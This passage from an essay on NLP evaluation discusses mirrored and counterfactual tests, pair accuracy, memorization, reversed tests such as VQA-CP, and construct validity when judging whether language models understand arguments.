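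The researchers then chose examples that a simple word-counting model or the partial-input model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the context so that the label changed. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is false. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara.

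There were 600 such examples, half from each dataset. On the SNLI half, RoBERTa's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change. It was only 42% when a neutral example became an entailment, although the paper reports accuracy consistently above 70%. On the other dataset, accuracy was about 75% for both directions of label change. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24% on the two halves, so the old cues favored the wrong labels. RoBERTa had learned to use the context even though it could have done fairly well without it.

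This result is a good reason not to infer from a partial-input score that a model ignores context. It doesn't change the conclusion about BERT on ARCT, because the mirrored test checked directly whether BERT used context, and BERT failed. One likely reason for the difference is that SNLI is hundreds of times larger than ARCT's training set. Srikanth and Rudinger describe using the full input as necessary for real inference, but they don't claim that it is sufficient.

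In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) examined ten datasets and found more mixed results. They replaced each example's premise with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". How often models switched depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 switched less often when the prompt contained more worked examples, although its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. The method needs no hand-written text, but it is an easier test than mirroring because a model can pass just by detecting that the two sentences are about different subjects.

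The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Niven and Kao's, that BERT could not use the claim to choose the right warrant after fine-tuning on ARCT's original training arguments. It remains unclear whether BERT had learned something that the cues overrode, or could have learned the task from better data.

### What 100 pairs can show

Conversely, people infer from a high score on a mirrored test that a model understands arguments, causes or whatever else the test is about. This assumes that only understanding could produce the score. Scoring each pair as a whole, instead of each answer separately, helps to check that assumption.

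The table compares four ways of answering 100 pairs of questions with two options per question. The joint cue in the third row applies to every pair and gives two right answers in 70 pairs and two wrong ones in 30. The last model answers 40 pairs correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 60.

| Strategy | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
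| Guess at random | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
| Follow a single-part cue | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Follow the joint cue | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Know 40 pairs, guess the rest | 55 | 30 | 15 | 70% | 55% |

Pair accuracy separates the model that guesses from the model that follows a single-part cue, which ordinary accuracy can't do. It would have been a useful addition to the ARCT results. But it doesn't reveal the joint cue. The model that follows that cue has a higher pair accuracy than the one that has learned 40 of the answers, although their ordinary accuracy is the same.

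Accuracy limits what pair accuracy can be. If R is the share of pairs with both answers right and U the share with exactly one right, then

accuracy = R + U/2.

At 70% accuracy, R can therefore be anything from 40% to 70%. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose judging a model's consistency relative to what is possible at its accuracy, with a model at the maximum scoring 100%. The joint-cue model in the table would score 100%, so even a perfect score has to be read together with an analysis of the data.

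The Winograd Schema Challenge has used paired questions since 2012. In its best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to say what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. RoBERTa's accuracy was 89.7% on single questions and 79.4% on pairs. With 136 pairs, these percentages mean that it got both questions right in 108 pairs and one right in the other 28.

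If errors were scattered at random, an accuracy of 89.7% would give a pair accuracy of about 80.5% (0.897²), so the ten-point drop is not by itself evidence of cues. Pair accuracy should be compared with the square of accuracy before a drop between the two counts as evidence.

Elazar and colleagues point out that a pair still counts as solved if a cue works for both members. In one of their examples, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. If the other version says "slow", a model can get both right by associating racecars with speed and buses with slowness. When RoBERTa was given only the last part of each sentence, such as "because it is too large", it got both members right in 33.9% of the pairs that could be shortened this way, compared with 25% for guessing.

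Researchers still use pair scoring. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports pair scores for six large models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physics and social understanding. A model gets credit for a pair only if it assigns the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one in both contexts. The averages for the four areas were between 81% and 85%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. *DecisionPivot* calculates this baseline by multiplying the chances of guessing each question correctly, which gives 12.5% for three questions with two options each and 6.25% for two questions with four options each.

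A test can also pair questions that have the same answer, which catches a different weakness. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described people standing in a line and asked whether one was in front of another. The second version of each question changed some statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", to the equivalent "Bob is behind Amy" and reordered them. When the line had 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. A model that always says "yes" would get both versions right in half of these pairs, but in no mirrored yes-or-no pairs, because the two questions in a mirrored pair have opposite answers.

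### Memorized answers and narrow coverage

A model may also score well because it saw the test during training. Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-3's training data included some of the Winograd questions. How well mirroring protects against this depends on which half the model has seen:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized the originals, guesses on the mirrored half | 75% | 50% |
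| Memorized the originals, repeats those answers on the mirrored half | 50% | 0% |
| Memorized both halves | 100% | 100% |

Mirrored examples are a good check for whether a model has memorized the originals, as long as the mirrored half is new to the model. The mirrored ARCT questions have been online for years, so a high score from a current model would need to be checked with newly written pairs.

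Even without cues or memorized answers, a score covers only the kinds of examples in the test. In Jiang and Zhai's tests, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort answered 99.9% of the original questions and 99.4% of the reworded ones correctly on lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the reworded questions. The separate test also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop, but readers could not have predicted it from the earlier, nearly perfect scores.

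A model could also pass their test without the reasoning it seems to require. The questions always concern the two people at the ends of the line. Each of them appears in only one statement, and that statement shows which end the person is at. A model that used this pattern could answer without following the chain from one person to the next. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge the shortcut, and say that success supports conclusions only about the range they tested.

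The mirrored ARCT test covers 444 arguments from one newspaper's comment pages, each changed in the same way. A model with a pair accuracy of 95% would have shown that it can tell which of two warrants fits a claim and which fits its negation. Finding an unstated assumption without a list to choose from and noticing that an argument is bad are different skills, which the test doesn't measure.

### Balanced and reversed tests

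A mirrored test should also make it pointless to bet *against* a cue. Whether it does depends on whether the test is balanced or reversed. Suppose a cue gives the right answer to 80% of ordinary two-option questions:

| Strategy | Ordinary test | Balanced test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Choose the other option | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

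A low score on a reversed test is good evidence that a model relies on the cue. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may just have learned to choose the opposite of the answer the cue suggests. Research on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photos, has used both mirrored and reversed tests.

In the original VQA dataset, the questions often gave away the answers. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. People had written the questions while looking at the photos, so they tended to ask about things that were there.

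The team's remedy, VQA v2, keeps the question and changes the photo. Crowdworkers saw 24 photos similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photo. A model that receives only the question has to give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

The balance is imperfect. Workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common answer to the new photo was the same as before. A model that saw only the questions scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 43.0% after training and testing on the balanced one. Most questions have many possible answers, so 43% is far better than guessing. MCB, the best of the models that also used the photos, scored 59.1%.

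In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) noted that the common answers in VQA v2 were still much the same in training and testing, so learning them still improved a model's score. They rearranged the data into a reversed test called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" are in the training set, "white" is almost never the right answer to such a question in the test set.

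| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the type of question | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN, with photos | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB, with photos | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The models that used photos also lost more than 20 points, although both tests used the same kind of photos. The drop shows how much these models had relied on the usual answers.

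Many researchers then developed methods to raise scores on VQA-CP, and the scores rose. Teney and colleagues (2020) examined these methods in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* and found that most took advantage of how the test was built. For a given type of question, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and the reverse. If 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no", a program that says "no" nine times out of ten at random will score

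0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

They built one program that does this and another that takes an ordinary trained model and rules out its top answer. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions, both on the reversed test and on questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers are still common.

| Method | Held-out training questions | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, as common as in training | 70.1% | 25.9% |
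| Random answers, with frequencies inverted | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary trained model | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| Same model, favorite answer ruled out | 44.1% | 82.4% |

The program with inverted frequencies uses neither the photo nor most of the question, but it beat every published method in the comparison on yes-or-no questions. On questions with more varied answers, such as "What is the person doing?", it scored almost zero.

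Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP came without a validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This favors choices that happen to reverse the answers. To check that a method still worked on ordinary questions, they trained a new copy of the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and a method that steers the model away from common answers does little harm. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the *same* trained model on both kinds of question, and concentrating on questions with varied answers.

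This advice applies to both the FEVER test with only the new pairs and the hard COPA questions, since the cues are reversed in both. Lee and colleagues' comparison of methods on FEVER did report the same models' scores on ordinary claims. Those scores barely fell, so the gains on the new pairs can't have come from simply reversing the cues.

### Positions on understanding

Some of the disagreement about these results comes from the word "understanding". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense and 49% disagreed. Those who disagree often argue that words get their meaning from experience. For instance, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle.

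No mirrored test could settle that dispute, because the dispute is about what a model has experienced, not which answers it gives. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, makes a related point about the argument that models can't learn meaning from text alone. If "meaning" refers to the connection between language and the world outside it, the argument may well be right, but we can't use it to predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks.

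Mitchell and Krakauer use ARCT as their main example of a misleading score. They suspect that very large models can pick up correlations far too complex for people to notice, and that any test may contain enough of these for a model to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. They argue that people understand through concepts and causal models, which work with little data and carry over to new situations.

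They also ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious" if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. They are open to describing this as a different kind of understanding, and call for methods that reveal how a model produces its answers.

Hidden correlations are a less convincing objection to a well-made crossed test than to an ordinary benchmark, because any that remain must connect the context with the text. They are still hard to rule out, since no list of excluded cues is ever complete. At some point, though, a correlation that reliably connects claims with the right warrants, including for new subjects, is hard to distinguish from knowing how arguments work.

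Bowman worries about the opposite error, arguing that researchers had become so wary of hype that they often described current systems as less capable than they were. One cause was that they relied on old results. In a sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed language models, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd challenge, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, got 96%.

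The paper lists Niven and Kao's result among those that exposed real weaknesses. It proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. For the ARCT result, the model was BERT, which is far weaker than today's models, and the test was designed to cancel the statistical cues in the warrants.

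Bowman is particularly critical of tests made up only of questions that some model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will do badly too, whatever their abilities. The criticism doesn't apply to the mirrored ARCT test, although Niven and Kao called it "adversarial". They mirrored every argument, not just those BERT got wrong.

Bowman also gives practical reasons for caution. A company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who say that it understands nothing, including when they warn that it is biased. Understating what models can do also leaves people less prepared for the risks of more capable ones.

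What a score shows depends largely on whether the test measures the ability it is named for, which psychologists call construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly treat a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

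The review recommends separately testing any other skills that a task requires. For example, Voudouris and colleagues explain that language models used to do badly at arithmetic with large numbers partly because they process common groups of digits as single units, and that they improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem. The models' low scores had therefore reflected how they read numbers as well as how they added them.

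ARCT items also test several skills at once. In the negated item about Google, a model has to notice the negation, know what a search engine is, and see which warrant connects the reason to the claim. A tester could test the first two skills separately, for example by having the model paraphrase the negated claim and answer a few factual questions about Google. If the model did both correctly and still chose the wrong warrant, the failure would be much better evidence about its comprehension of arguments.
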